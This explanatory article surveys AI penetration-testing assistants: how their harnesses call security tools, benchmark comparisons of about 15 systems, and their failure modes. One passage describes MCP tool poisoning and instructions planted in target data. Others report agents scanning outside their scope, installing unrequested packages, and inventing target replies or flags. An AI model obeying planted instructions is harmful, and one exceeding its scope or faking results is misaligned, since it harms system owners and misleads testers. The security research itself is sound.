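# AI penetration-testing assistants: how they choose and run security tools, and where they fail

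## What penetration-testing assistants do

A penetration test is an authorized, simulated attack on a computer system. The owner of a website or an office network asks testers to break in using real attackers' methods and explain how they did it, so that the owner can fix the weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK penetration testing* compares it to a health check, which can catch high blood pressure before it does harm. The work is slow and takes expertise. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one comprehensive test at $2,500 to $50,000 and reports that testers have to complete about 71% of projects in a single week.

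Penetration-testing assistants are AI systems that do part of a penetration tester's work. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads what the testers know about the target and proposes the next step. Depending on the assistant, either a person or the software then carries out that step.

### Phases and permission

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards institute NIST, divides a penetration test into four phases. During planning, the testers and the target's owner agree on rules and goals before anyone touches the target. During discovery, the testers gather information about the target, which is called reconnaissance, and then compare what they found against lists of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to confirm that a weakness is real by using it to gain access or data, which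 is called exploitation. After a successful attack, they often return to discovery, because access to one machine can reveal others that an outsider could not see. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases and ends with a document that describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends repairs.

Other authors divide the process into five phases or a different set of four, and NIST notes that many groupings are acceptable. For automation, how testers search matters more than how the phases are labeled. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as a broad look at everything the target exposes, followed by deeper work on the paths that seem promising. The tester must repeatedly decide whether to abandon a path.

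A penetration test and a criminal intrusion can look identical to the target, because both use the same tools and send the same traffic. The legal difference is the owner's permission. Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with intent to access a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The first offence in the American counterpart, *18 USC 1030*, likewise requires access "without authorization or exceeding authorized access". In 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). The policy did not change the statute, so testers still want the owner's written consent.

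The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, an industry guide, separates the scope, which defines what the testers may test, from the rules of engagement, which define how (*Pre-engagement Interactions*). NIST advises listing the permitted systems by network address and, separately, the systems that are off limits, such as a payroll database too important to risk. If some of the owner's machines sit on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) explains that even a covert test, which the organization's IT staff know nothing about, needs the full knowledge and permission of upper management. Even with permission, a penetration test launches real attacks on real systems, and NIST warns that experienced testers can't eliminate the risk of damaging them.

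### Three tools and what they show

A port scanner sends traffic to a machine's ports, the numbered channels on which its programs accept connections, and lists the ones that respond. It can often identify the program behind each port and its version, sometimes from a short banner that the program sends to whoever connects. An administrator can alter the banner, so it isn't proof. The scanner doesn't list vulnerabilities, so someone still has to work out whether a given version has a known flaw. NIST observes that scanning is highly automated but interpreting the results is not. Language models are attractive here largely because they can do some of that interpretation.

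A vulnerability scanner also matches what it finds against a database of known weaknesses. It is fast, but it reports many weaknesses that do not exist (false positives). It also rates each weakness in isolation, so it may mark several flaws as low-risk even when they add up to a serious one. It can overrate risks too. For example, it might flag a file server as a moderate risk because the server sends passwords unencrypted, when the owner uses it only for public downloads that need no password. A penetration test avoids both false positives and misjudged risks by trying to exploit the weaknesses, alone and in combination.

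A web proxy sits between the tester's browser and a web application. It records each request and reply, and the tester can change a request, send it again and compare the replies. This shows how the application handles input that its own pages would never produce. The first assistants worked only in text, so Burp Suite, a widely used proxy with a graphical interface, was awkward for them to use.

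### One turn of the loop

The model at the center of an assistant takes in and produces text, so it cannot reach a server on its own. The software around it, called the harness, passes it information, runs tools for it and stores the results. Some studies call the harness a framework, a scaffold or a client. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a particular tool with particular inputs.

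On a practice server like the one *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses as an illustration, a port scan might find three open ports: one for file transfer, one for remote login and one for a website. The harness adds the scan's output to the model's input. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, perhaps that the website gives an outsider the most to explore. It then writes a tool call, with the server's address as the input, for a tool that looks for pages the site does not link to. The harness runs the tool and returns whatever it prints, including error messages, to the model, and the next turn begins. If the tool found a hidden login page, the model may suggest examining it. If the tool crashed, the model has to recognize the crash from the output and try something else.

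Peng and colleagues describe this cycle as observe, think, act. A single test may start from one sentence of description or one web address and take dozens or hundreds of operations. During the test, the model's only information about the server is the text it receives from the harness, so shortened or garbled output affects the conclusions it can reach.

### Advisers and acting assistants

An assistant acts as an adviser when a person, instead of a harness, carries out its instructions. Deng and colleagues tested three chatbots of 2023 this way: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's Bard. The chatbot named a step, and a certified penetration tester carried it out and typed the result back in. To measure the chatbot's ability rather than the tester's, the researchers told the testers to follow instructions exactly, even obviously mistaken ones, and to report the results without comment.

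The chatbots' scores reflect a little of the testers' own skill, because the testers made two reasonable allowances. When a chatbot's instructions called for Burp Suite, the tester operated it from their own knowledge and then described each action and response in words. The testers also corrected instructions that would have worked in an older version of a tool.

In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) sort these systems into three groups: autonomous attackers that work with minimal oversight, assistants that recommend steps to a human expert, and hybrids that divide the job among several AI components with separate roles. They class PentestGPT as a hybrid, although a human carries out its advice. The hybrid label describes a system's internal design and doesn't specify whether a person or the system carries out the steps. That distinction matters for safety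 because a person using an adviser sees every step before it reaches the target and can refuse it, whereas an assistant that acts on its own allows this only if its harness pauses for approval.

### From PentestGPT to the systems of 2026

PentestGPT, the best-known early adviser, grew out of that 2023 chatbot study, in which Deng and colleagues noticed that the chatbots handled individual steps well but lost track of the test as a whole. PentestGPT therefore splits the work among three modules, each with its own conversation with the model. One maintains the overall plan, another turns the next task into detailed instructions for the user, and the third condenses long tool outputs. On the researchers' benchmark of 13 practice machines, PentestGPT running on GPT-4 completed 58.6% more subtasks than GPT-4 alone.

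*Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) concludes that human intelligence played some role in PentestGPT's results, though nobody had yet measured how much. The paper examined a demonstration in which PentestGPT's developer used it to break into a practice machine. At one point a firewall caused a tool to fail, and the developer worked out the cause without the assistant's help.

The next step was to let the software run tests itself. *AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025), published in May 2025, describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that does this with a high degree of autonomy. Henke compared it with using ChatGPT by hand on three machines from Hack The Box, a training platform. AutoPentest saved the user some typing and did slightly better, but both approaches completed between 15% and 25% of the subtasks. AutoPentest cost $96.20 over all the experiments, while a month of ChatGPT cost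 $20.

By early 2026, systems that run tests themselves were the norm in research. PentestGPT v2, which Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced that February, runs tests through interfaces to 38 security tools and estimates how hard each line of attack will be before pursuing it. Volunteers had also modified the original PentestGPT to work from start to finish without a person. The name therefore covers at least three different systems, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others. General coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi CLI, were also available by then. They are built to write and run software, but they can also run security tools such as port scanners, and they need only a short prompt to start a security test.

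### Practice targets and the 15-system comparison

Researchers mostly test assistants on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice targets that each hide a secret string called the flag. An assistant succeeds if it submits the right string, so no one needs to judge the quality of its work. Researchers rarely test assistants on real clients' systems, where the reports are confidential and mistakes cost money.

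Deng and colleagues (2026) point out that the designer of a challenge guarantees that a solution exists, often along a single path, while a real system may have no exploitable weakness or may require a search across a large network. A typical challenge also runs only one service in one isolated container. Peng and colleagues therefore treat such challenges as tests of particular technical skills and do not draw conclusions from them about planning a complete attack.

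Old challenges also have solutions on the internet, which may be in a model's training data. Peng and colleagues cite earlier research on one public set of challenges, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out an entire exchange with the target, including the target's replies, without waiting for real output in 38.4% of its runs. In some runs, the model produced the answer from memory.

With these problems in view, Peng and colleagues designed the comparison that they published in April 2026. Earlier papers had each tested their own system on their own targets, so a reader could not tell whether a good score came from the harness, the model or an easy set of challenges. The researchers searched papers, code repositories and competition entries up to January 1, 2026, and looked for systems with public code, a distinctive design and the ability to complete a test from end to end. They chose 13.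 They then added two baselines, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, each with a simple prompt and the same set of tools, to see what a coding agent could do without any purpose-built machinery. (The answer was that both outscored most of the 13.)

All the systems in the main comparison used the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, and attempted the same 22 web challenges. These came from a set of 104 that the security company XBOW had commissioned from professional testing firms and kept confidential until release. The set also includes a marker meant to keep it out of AI training data, which helps only if developers comply. A flag earned two points on the nine easy challenges, three on the nine medium ones and five on the four hard ones. Each system attempted each challenge twice, starting afresh both times, so the maximum score was 130.

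Running 15 systems twice on each of 22 challenges produced 660 traces, the full records of what an assistant wrote, which tools it called and what came back. Further experiments with other models, or with tools and reference material removed, brought the total above 1,500. More than 15 people with a background in cybersecurity, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, read all of the traces over four months. This reading is the most valuable part of the study because a trace, unlike a score, can show whether an assistant that missed the flag overlooked the weakness, misused a tool, or invented a flag and stopped.

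With two attempts per challenge, one lucky flag on a hard challenge adds five points, so I would not read much into a five-point gap between two systems. Running the systems on the same model isolates the effect of the harness, but it may also penalize a harness tuned for a different model. The differences between designs may shrink as models improve. When Deng and colleagues (2026) ran five systems on all 104 XBOW challenges, completion rates ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with the newer GPT-5.

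## How the assistant runs a tool and reads the result

A tool call can fail at several points between the model's request and the returned output, even if the model chose a sensible tool.

### From request to result

The harness puts a description of each available tool into the model's input so that the model can request it. The description usually includes the tool's name, a few sentences on what it does and a list of the inputs it takes. The model then requests a tool in its reply, using a format that the harness can separate from the surrounding reasoning.

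The harness converts the request into a command and starts the program. A command-line program prints its results to standard output, prints its errors to standard error and reads typed input from standard input. The harness collects the printed text until the program finishes or a time limit runs out. It may shorten or reformat the text before passing it to the model.

Small conventions in how a harness handles the model's replies can decide the outcome of a test. In XBow-Competition, one of the 15 systems that Peng and colleagues compared, the harness assumes the model has finished when a reply contains no tool call. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, some runs ended after about 20 of a possible 100 rounds because the model switched from exploring to summarizing. Some of those runs might have continued if the harness had prompted the model to confirm that it was done.

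### Four kinds of connection

The simplest connection is a raw command line. The model writes a command as a person would type it, and the harness runs it unchanged. The model can use any program on the machine without the developer having to write anything for each tool. However, nothing checks the command before it runs, and the model has to interpret the raw output. The developer also has to decide whether state should carry over between commands. Henke's AutoPentest offers both a temporary session, which starts clean for each command, and a persistent one, which keeps its state.

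Direct access to a command line can help. Peng and colleagues compared Claude Code using a terminal with Tinyctfer, a system that also runs on Claude Code but makes the model write a Python script for each check. On one web challenge, the model in the terminal could send a test input and read the site's reply immediately, while Tinyctfer first had to write, run and sometimes debug a script. Tinyctfer's script recorded only that the site had blocked an input, but the terminal showed the site's message about what it had rejected. Tinyctfer failed that challenge. Across all 22 challenges, though, the two systems scored 69 and 68 points out of 130, so the extra step was not a large handicap.

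With function calls, the developer declares each tool as a function with named inputs. The model supplies the values and the harness writes the command, so the model doesn't have to recall each program's syntax and the harness can reject a bad value. However, the declarations and the code behind them are specific to one assistant. Each new tool gives the developer more to maintain, and the model can't use an option that the developer left out unless it also has a command line.

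The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, moves the tools into separate programs called servers. The assistant gets a list of tools from each server, then sends requests to run them and receives the results. *PentestMCP* (Ezetta and Feng, 2025) describes a library of such servers for tasks from network scanning to exploitation, which developers can combine into different assistants. Separate servers can also prevent one component from using another's tools. The PTFusion system, for example, does this by giving its reconnaissance and attack components different servers.

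To the model, an MCP tool looks much like any other function call. The protocol standardizes how requests and results travel, but a server can still offer a raw command line through a single function. *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant using MCP typically has to resend the full tool definitions to the model at every interaction. This adds to the running cost, because providers charge by the token, the word fragment in which models process text. Long definitions are expensive with other connections too. In SickHackShark, another of the 15 systems, they take up about 7,000 tokens.

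The protocol also creates new ways to attack the assistant. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), tool descriptions, input descriptions and results enter the model's input word for word, and the harness does not validate them. A malicious server can therefore plant instructions in a description, which the model reads as trusted text. The server can also have the same security flaws as any other code, as *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out. A server on the user's machine runs with that user's permissions, according to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), so a flaw in it may expose the user's files as well as the test.

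Even a non-malicious server may return malicious text. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) notes that a typical tool call reads outside data and returns a free-form result. In a penetration test, much of that data comes from the target, where someone may have planted instructions for the assistant to read. *PentestChain* (2026) describes a testing system that offers attack tools over MCP, so its designers treat the connection itself as a possible target.

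The fourth option is to control a graphical program through its screen. Peng and colleagues describe HackWorld, in which Burp Suite and similar tools keep their normal desktop windows. A model that accepts images receives a screenshot and a structured list of the items on the screen. It replies with a click or typing, which other software carries out. This lets the model use tools that have no text interface, and web pages whose behavior depends on a sequence of actions in a browser. The model has to judge from the next screenshot whether a click worked, since a graphical program may not return a clear error message. Peng and colleagues describe the approach as only preliminarily validated.

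An assistant can sometimes use a web proxy without controlling its screen. Tinyctfer intercepts and changes web traffic by calling functions, and PentestGPT v2 includes the proxy Burp Suite among the tools it calls with declared inputs. AutoPentest controls a browser through Playwright, a library that lets code operate web pages. With these text-based methods, the assistant doesn't have to read a screen, but it can use only the features that someone has connected.

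### Typed interfaces and their measured effect

Assistants often choose the right kind of attack but write a malformed command. Deng and colleagues analyzed 200 failed runs from five earlier systems and attributed 26% of the failures to missing tools and incorrect syntax combined. Misread output and gaps in knowledge accounted for another 16%. The remaining 58% were failures of planning and memory, which better tools would not have fixed.

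PentestGPT v2 is designed to prevent tool errors with typed interfaces, which are function calls with stricter declarations. Each interface specifies every input's type, default value and rules for valid values. It also specifies the form of the output, what must be true before the tool runs and what should be true afterwards.

A port number must be a whole number from 1 to 65,535. If the model writes a larger number, the software can reject the call before any traffic reaches the target. In the STRIATUM-CTF system, the software sends the rejection back to the model, which can correct the call and try again. After a successful scan, code can turn the text output into separate fields for each port, service and version, so the model doesn't have to extract them itself.

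These checks catch malformed values but don't prevent bad decisions. A well-formed address can still belong to another company, so keeping an assistant within its authorized scope requires separate rules.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect by adding the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time, using GPT-5.2 in its extended-reasoning mode. A version with only a raw command line and simple prompting solved 54% of the 104 XBOW web challenges. Adding the tool layer raised this to 68%, or about 15 more challenges. Results on this set varied by only two or three points between trials, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

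The tool layer helped much less on longer tasks. On 13 practice machines that required a complete break-in, the assistant succeeded on nine with the tool layer and eight without it, a difference within the variation between trials. On a practice Windows network with five machines, it took over two with or without the tool layer. Deng and colleagues conclude that planning limited the assistant there.

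The experiment added typed interfaces together with two other parts of the tool layer, so the 14-point gain cannot be credited to typed interfaces alone. The other parts are "skills", which are prepared sequences of tools with alternatives if one fails, and a search system that retrieves documentation about tools and vulnerabilities.

Another result in the paper suggests that documentation may account for much of the gain. When the researchers gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation and usage instructions it lacked, its completion rate on the XBOW challenges rose from 27% to 38%. The 27% figure matches its score with GPT-4o, an older model that may have needed these instructions more than GPT-5.2 did.

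### What the STRIATUM-CTF study measured

In a March 2026 study, Hugglestone and colleagues argue more broadly that MCP significantly reduces hallucination, including invented command options, compared with simpler ways of prompting a model. Their system, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, won a university capture-the-flag contest against 21 human teams in November 2025. The win shows that the whole system worked well, but no version without MCP competed, so it doesn't show how much MCP helped.

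In their controlled experiment, the researchers ran the system on 15 challenges, three times each, under four conditions, for a total of 180 runs. Every condition used MCP, so the experiment doesn't compare results with and without it. The conditions differed in their written guidance, which ranged from 4,147 lines of attack templates and lessons from past failures down to 55 lines that only defined the servers and their tools. For the condition with the least guidance, the researchers also removed a script that classified each challenge in advance.

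The system succeeded in 39 of 45 runs (86.7%) with full guidance and 35 of 45 (77.8%) with minimal guidance. The difference was not statistically significant, and average solving time rose only from 17.1 to 20.1 minutes. Hugglestone and colleagues consider this consistent with their view that the checks in the protocol layer drive performance, though they note that the sample is small. The result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve most of these challenges through any reasonable connection.

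The experiment measured what extra documentation adds to a system that already uses MCP, and on average it added little. It mattered more on some challenges. One required the assistant to infer a PIN from small differences in response time. The minimal version failed all three attempts because it tried an unsuitable method, while a version with attack templates succeeded twice. But the full version succeeded only once, so three attempts are too few to tell how much the guidance helped.

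The 15-system comparison doesn't show whether the connection method affects performance either. LuaN1aoAgent, XBow-Competition and Tinyctfer all connect their tools through MCP, and they scored 83, 77 and 68. Cruiser and CHYing use ordinary function calls and scored 42 and 40. But Peng and colleagues attribute much of Cruiser and CHYing's weakness to how they store and share information, and Tinyctfer and XBow-Competition had the advantage of starting from mature coding agents. A fair test would run the same assistant twice with the same tools, changing only how it connects to them.

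### Blocked processes, oversized outputs and unrequested installations

Some failures in the comparison had little to do with choosing or writing a command. On one challenge, a system called VulnBot needed a tool that the practice environment did not let it install. It tried to run the tool without checking whether the installation had worked. The operating system reported that the command was missing and displayed a yes-or-no prompt to install it. VulnBot had no way to answer the prompt, so the process hung.

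Peng and colleagues explain that most current harnesses monitor only a program's standard output, so they cannot distinguish a program waiting for input, such as a keypress, from one that is working slowly. CyberStrikeAI, another of the 15 systems, stalled in similar ways.

VulnBot has a time limit, but each blocked command can still take 120 seconds before the next one starts. It also opens a new remote connection for every execution. On the medium-difficulty challenges it solved, VulnBot averaged 75 minutes, compared with about 10 for CTFSOLVER, the highest-scoring system. Blocked commands were only one cause of the gap, because CTFSOLVER also explores several lines of attack in parallel.

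A shorter time limit would reduce the waiting but could cut off legitimate scans, and it wouldn't help with tools that are interactive by design. Metasploit, a widely used exploitation program, can require several inputs, each depending on the previous response. To use it this way, the harness must keep a session open and let the model read partial output before sending more input.

Too much output can be as damaging as none. On one of the hard challenges, CTFSOLVER tried a long series of user numbers on an administrator's page. That single tool call returned more text than the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the session crashed. CTFSOLVER usually avoids this by dividing the work into short tasks, but that couldn't help when a single result was too large.

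Summarizing the conversation later does not help if the model cannot take in the latest result. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend setting limits on a tool's output before the call runs. Existing assistants handle long output differently. AutoPentest keeps only the beginning and end, which takes little processing but can discard an important line in the middle. EnIGMA saves the output to a file and tells the model how to open it. This keeps all the information, but the model needs another step to read the file and may not look in the right place.

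Peng and colleagues found that VulnBot and the automated version of PentestGPT also installed outside Python packages that nobody had asked for. This changes the test environment, which makes results harder to reproduce, and a package may contain malicious code. Hugglestone and colleagues note that models sometimes invent package names too. An attacker can publish a malicious package under a commonly invented name and wait for an assistant to install it. On a real job, the machine running the assistant may hold a client's passwords and a list of its weaknesses, so a malicious package could do more harm than on a practice target.

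### Cylab's trial of HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI is an open-source MCP server that supports 127 security tools, according to its documentation. Debatty (2026) tested it in *Experimenting with AI driven pentesting*, which the Belgian research group Cylab published that September. He installed it on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools, and found that 73 tools were available. He then connected it to a language model through a desktop program called 5ire and asked the model to perform penetration tests.

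Debatty called the results "inconclusive". HexStrike AI ran some tools with the wrong arguments, which made the command either fail completely or scan something entirely outside the intended scope. Other tools timed out. On web applications larger than a toy example, the tests took so long that 5ire itself hung and timed out. He judged the system unreliable for professional use and noted that its code had last changed in September 2025, almost a year earlier.

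This was one person's trial, and the post doesn't name the model or count how often each error occurred, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. A different model or desktop program might have done better. Debatty blames HexStrike AI for the wrong arguments, which is plausible because an MCP server can receive a well-formed request and still build the wrong command from it. The out-of-scope scan is the most serious of these errors because scanning the wrong system sends traffic to a machine whose owner may never have agreed to a test.

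## How it chooses among tools

Each tool call involves three decisions: whether to use a tool, which tool to use, and what inputs to give it. Suppose a scan has revealed a login page on a practice server. The model could keep reasoning about what it knows, or it could examine the page with a tool. If it uses a tool, it could send a single web request, write a short Python script or start a vulnerability scanner. It then has to supply the right address and options.

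Assistants seldom make the first decision explicitly. Peng and colleagues observe that it usually follows from the plan. For example, a plan that calls for a list of open ports already implies a scan. They therefore focus on the other two decisions.

Few researchers measure any of the three directly. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of 100 papers, found that 51% report how often the system succeeded but only 1% report how accurate its tool calls were, even though nearly all the surveyed systems use tools. Most of the evidence on tool choice therefore comes from final scores and from people reading traces.

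### Picking the tool and filling in the inputs

*KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) measures the second and third decisions separately. Its 5,000 plain-language requests cover 1,642 security tools, and each request has a reference command. A model reads a request and writes a command, and software scores the tool name, the options and the other values without running the command. In the first and hardest condition, the model sees only the request. In the second, it also gets a list of 20 tool names that includes the right one. In the third, it also gets the official documentation for those 20 tools.

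Given only the request, no open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) wrote more than 42% of the commands exactly right. Li and colleagues identify the inputs, rather than the choice of tool, as the main bottleneck.

Exact matching is a strict standard because a different tool that would do the same job counts as wrong, although alternative names for the same option are accepted. The models also had one try each, while an assistant in a real test can read an error message and correct itself. So 42% probably understates how often these models would eventually get a tool to work. However, a command with a valid but wrong input may run without an error message to alert the assistant to the mistake.

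Documentation helps a model write a tool's inputs, but the model still makes mistakes. To build the test, the researchers had Alibaba's Qwen3-Max write commands based on each tool's official manual. They inspected a first batch by hand and found invented or misspelled options in more than half of the commands. Automated checks, trial runs in an isolated environment, human review and the removal of near-duplicates cut about 27,700 examples to 8,504. Training on part of the cleaned set raised a small model's average score by 7.5 percentage points, to about the level of a model more than 80 times its size. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from a lack of specific knowledge, which a model can learn.

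Models given the same tools can also fail at different steps in choosing an exploit. In October 2025, Ezetta and Feng gave four models the same set of MCP tools and a practice machine with a well-known Windows flaw from 2017. OpenAI's GPT-4o misidentified the flaw and so chose the wrong exploit. xAI's Grok 4 identified it correctly but couldn't find a suitable exploit in Metasploit. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got both steps right. The test covered only one target, and all four models are now old.

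### What informs the choice

The model chooses from a set of tools that a developer has already selected. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) assessed ten widely used tools for a system that runs without a human present. It scored the effort of integrating each one, separating one-time engineering work from recurring organizational, legal and maintenance costs. A tool that would suit a test well may be missing because it is too expensive to keep running.

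Some harnesses narrow the choice further. Like PTFusion, xOffense gives each component its own set of tools, so each chooses from a shorter list. The sets in xOffense are for reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation. CHECKMATE stores attack actions as templates, each with conditions that must hold before it applies. Planning software matches the templates to the current situation, and the model only fills in a few values. In *PentestChain*, a fixed map supplies much of the attack logic, and the evaluation plan includes an AI-only version to measure how much the map contributes. These designs leave the model fewer ways to choose badly, but the assistant can't do anything the designers did not anticipate.

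The model chooses among its available tools by relying first on the tool descriptions and instructions in its input. Under LuaN1aoAgent's instructions, for example, the model should try the web-request tool first when it needs to check a single thing. The original PentestGPT includes correctly formatted example commands that the model can imitate.

The model's training also affects its choice, since popular tools and typical weaknesses appear widely on the public internet. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar studied general-purpose models on 54 practice websites, giving them minimal prompts and no testing method. Before most successes, the model had guessed the exact weakness to test for on a page, apparently by recognizing a familiar pattern. Such a guess largely determines which tool the model uses next.

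Output from earlier tools can confirm or overturn the model's guess. If a port scan reports a particular version of a program, the model can look for a tool or script that fits that version. The PentestAgent system searches its own database of attack scripts for that exact version.

A database of this kind is a knowledge base, a collection of documents that the harness can search during a test. Those for penetration testing contain technique guides, accounts of how people solved old challenges, and standard catalogues of weaknesses. Many systems search them by similarity of meaning, which finds relevant text even when the wording differs. Peng and colleagues point out that such a search can barely distinguish two versions of a program, even though the versions may have completely different flaws. Searching for exact words avoids that problem but fails when the database uses another name for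 the same program.

### General tools and call counts

Peng and colleagues distinguish general tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web request, from security tools built for one security task. In their comparison of 15 systems, successful runs relied mostly on general tools. This is probably partly because all 22 challenges were websites, and much of the work of testing a website is sending requests and reading the replies. Models are also trained heavily to write code, because their developers compete on it.

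Counting calls somewhat understates the use of security tools, because one call to a scanner can send hundreds of requests, while one call to a web-request tool usually sends one. Security tools can therefore send many of the requests even when they make up a small share of the calls.

In the CHYing system, the security tools went largely unused because of how the harness divided the work. Two components can carry out a step, one that writes scripts and one that has a full set of security tools. The harness uses the script writer unless the main model explicitly requests the other component, which Peng and colleagues found it rarely did.

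On harder challenges, most systems made more calls without changing the mix of tools. SickHackShark averaged 155 calls per success on easy challenges, about 233 on medium ones and 506 on hard ones. At every level, its to-do list, its web-request tool and its Python tool each made up roughly 18% to 27% of the calls.

More tool calls did not bring better results. A system called sub-agent-autopt averaged 801 calls per success on hard challenges but scored only 32 of the 130 possible points. That average comes from a single run, which captured one flag worth five points, but the system also made unusually many calls on easier challenges. Peng and colleagues attribute the high call counts to poor communication inside the harness. When the component that ran the tools failed, it passed back too little information, so the planning component assigned nearly the same task again.

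A low call count wasn't a reliable sign of quality either. H-Pentest, CyberStrikeAI and Cruiser made comparatively few calls and scored 48, 55 and 42. The two highest scorers, CTFSOLVER and LuaN1aoAgent, made more calls than most. These averages cover only successful runs, so they can't show whether agents stopped too early or kept repeating themselves in the failed ones.

SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* covers a study from mid-to-late 2025 that includes an example of the second problem. An AI agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding a weakness that a human tester found in five minutes with a more suitable tool.

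LuaN1aoAgent has an unusual built-in tool for breaking out of repetition. The tool does nothing to the target and only prompts the model to write down new possible attacks when it is stuck. It accounted for 11% to 20% of the agent's calls. LuaN1aoAgent also had the highest score on hard challenges, 15 of 40 points, and Peng and colleagues suggest that the tool may be one reason. This is still a guess, because nobody ran the system without the tool and 15 points is three flags.

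### Different models, different habits

Peng and colleagues also ran five models in each of two harnesses, XBow-Competition and CTFSOLVER. Models in the same harness had the same tools but used them differently. In XBow-Competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made 32% of its calls to the Python tool. It tended to write a script that prepared a test, sent it and processed the reply, while DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 tended to send one web request at a time and examine the reply.

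XBow-Competition also lets the model hand part of the job to a second agent, which starts with an empty context window. Of the five models, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used this feature, on a few of the harder challenges. In one, it identified the type of weakness in the site and delegated the exploitation. The second agent captured the flag without having to read the first agent's long history of failed attempts. Someone who had tested the harness only with the other four models might have concluded that the feature was useless.

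A model's choice of tools also depends on the harness. GPT-5.2 used Python for 32% of its calls in XBow-Competition but only 3% in CTFSOLVER, which offers more tools for specific jobs. It scored 55 in XBow-Competition and 74 in CTFSOLVER. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model does better when it spreads its calls across several suitable tools than when it relies on one general tool.

The evidence for that rule is thin. Another likely cause of GPT-5.2's low score in XBow-Competition is that the harness ended some of its runs early. DeepSeek's reasoning model spread its calls more evenly than DeepSeek-Chat in the same harness but scored lower, 68 against 77. Peng and colleagues attribute this exception to extra calls to tools with no security functions. That may be right, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the scores. In CTFSOLVER, DeepSeek-Chat made 79% of its calls to a single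 web-request tool and still scored 88.

### Thirty tools against 115

Peng and colleagues ran CyberStrikeAI with 30 tools and then with 115 to test whether a larger set, which is more likely to contain the right tool, improves results. The total score was 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115.

| CyberStrikeAI version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tools | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |
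| 115 tools | 32 | 21 | 5 | 58 |

With the larger set, the assistant captured two more easy flags and one more hard flag, but two fewer medium ones. Differences this small could easily be chance.

In the traces, the assistant with 115 tools used less common security tools more often as the challenges got harder, from about 20% of its calls on easy challenges to 41% on hard ones. With 30 tools, it couldn't do that, so it wrote its own substitutes in Python, which rose from 11% of its calls on easy challenges to 29% on medium ones. The substitutes were evidently good enough for medium challenges, where the smaller set did better. Peng and colleagues argue that they weren't good enough for hard ones, but their only evidence is the one hard flag that the larger set captured.

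One medium-difficulty challenge shows how an assistant can fail with a large set of tools. The site had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. The assistant had 115 tools, including XSSer, which is built to find such flaws, but it never called XSSer. It spent most of its turns on general tools and failed, while the version with 30 tools captured the flag.

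Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to the model having so many tools that it overlooked the relevant one. They recommend that harnesses select a small, relevant subset of tools for each task. Some systems already load information in stages. The model first sees only each item's name and a short description, then gets the full instructions when it selects one. This saves space in the context window, but the model still has to recognize the right item from its description.

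Tools can help when they add an ability that the assistant lacked. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on five web applications with 118 known weaknesses. When the models could only run commands and send web requests, they found 4% to 8% of the weaknesses. When they also had a browser-control tool and the web proxy Burp Suite, they found 10% to 19%.

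Dahiya and colleagues argue that the models could operate the tools but had no method for using them systematically. When the researchers gave agents the same two tools and a written testing procedure for each type of weakness, detection rose above 50%. That figure is an average across types of weakness rather than a share of all 118, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. The researchers also built the specialized agents and models that performed best, and they argue for products of that kind in their paper.

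Koyalwar reached nearly the opposite conclusion about method. He read 54 failed runs and found only one in which the model had failed to discover the weakness. In 46, it had attacked the right weakness but couldn't complete the attack. Both results may hold because the tasks differ. A good guess is enough on a practice site with one flag, but an assistant that has to find 118 weaknesses must keep choosing suitable tools after its first guesses run out.

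### Removing the knowledge base

A knowledge base is supposed to improve these choices by giving the model information missing from its training. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six systems and ran the challenges again. Without them, three systems improved clearly, a fourth gained one point, and two got worse.

| System | With knowledge base | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
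| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +15 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | +7 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | −6 |

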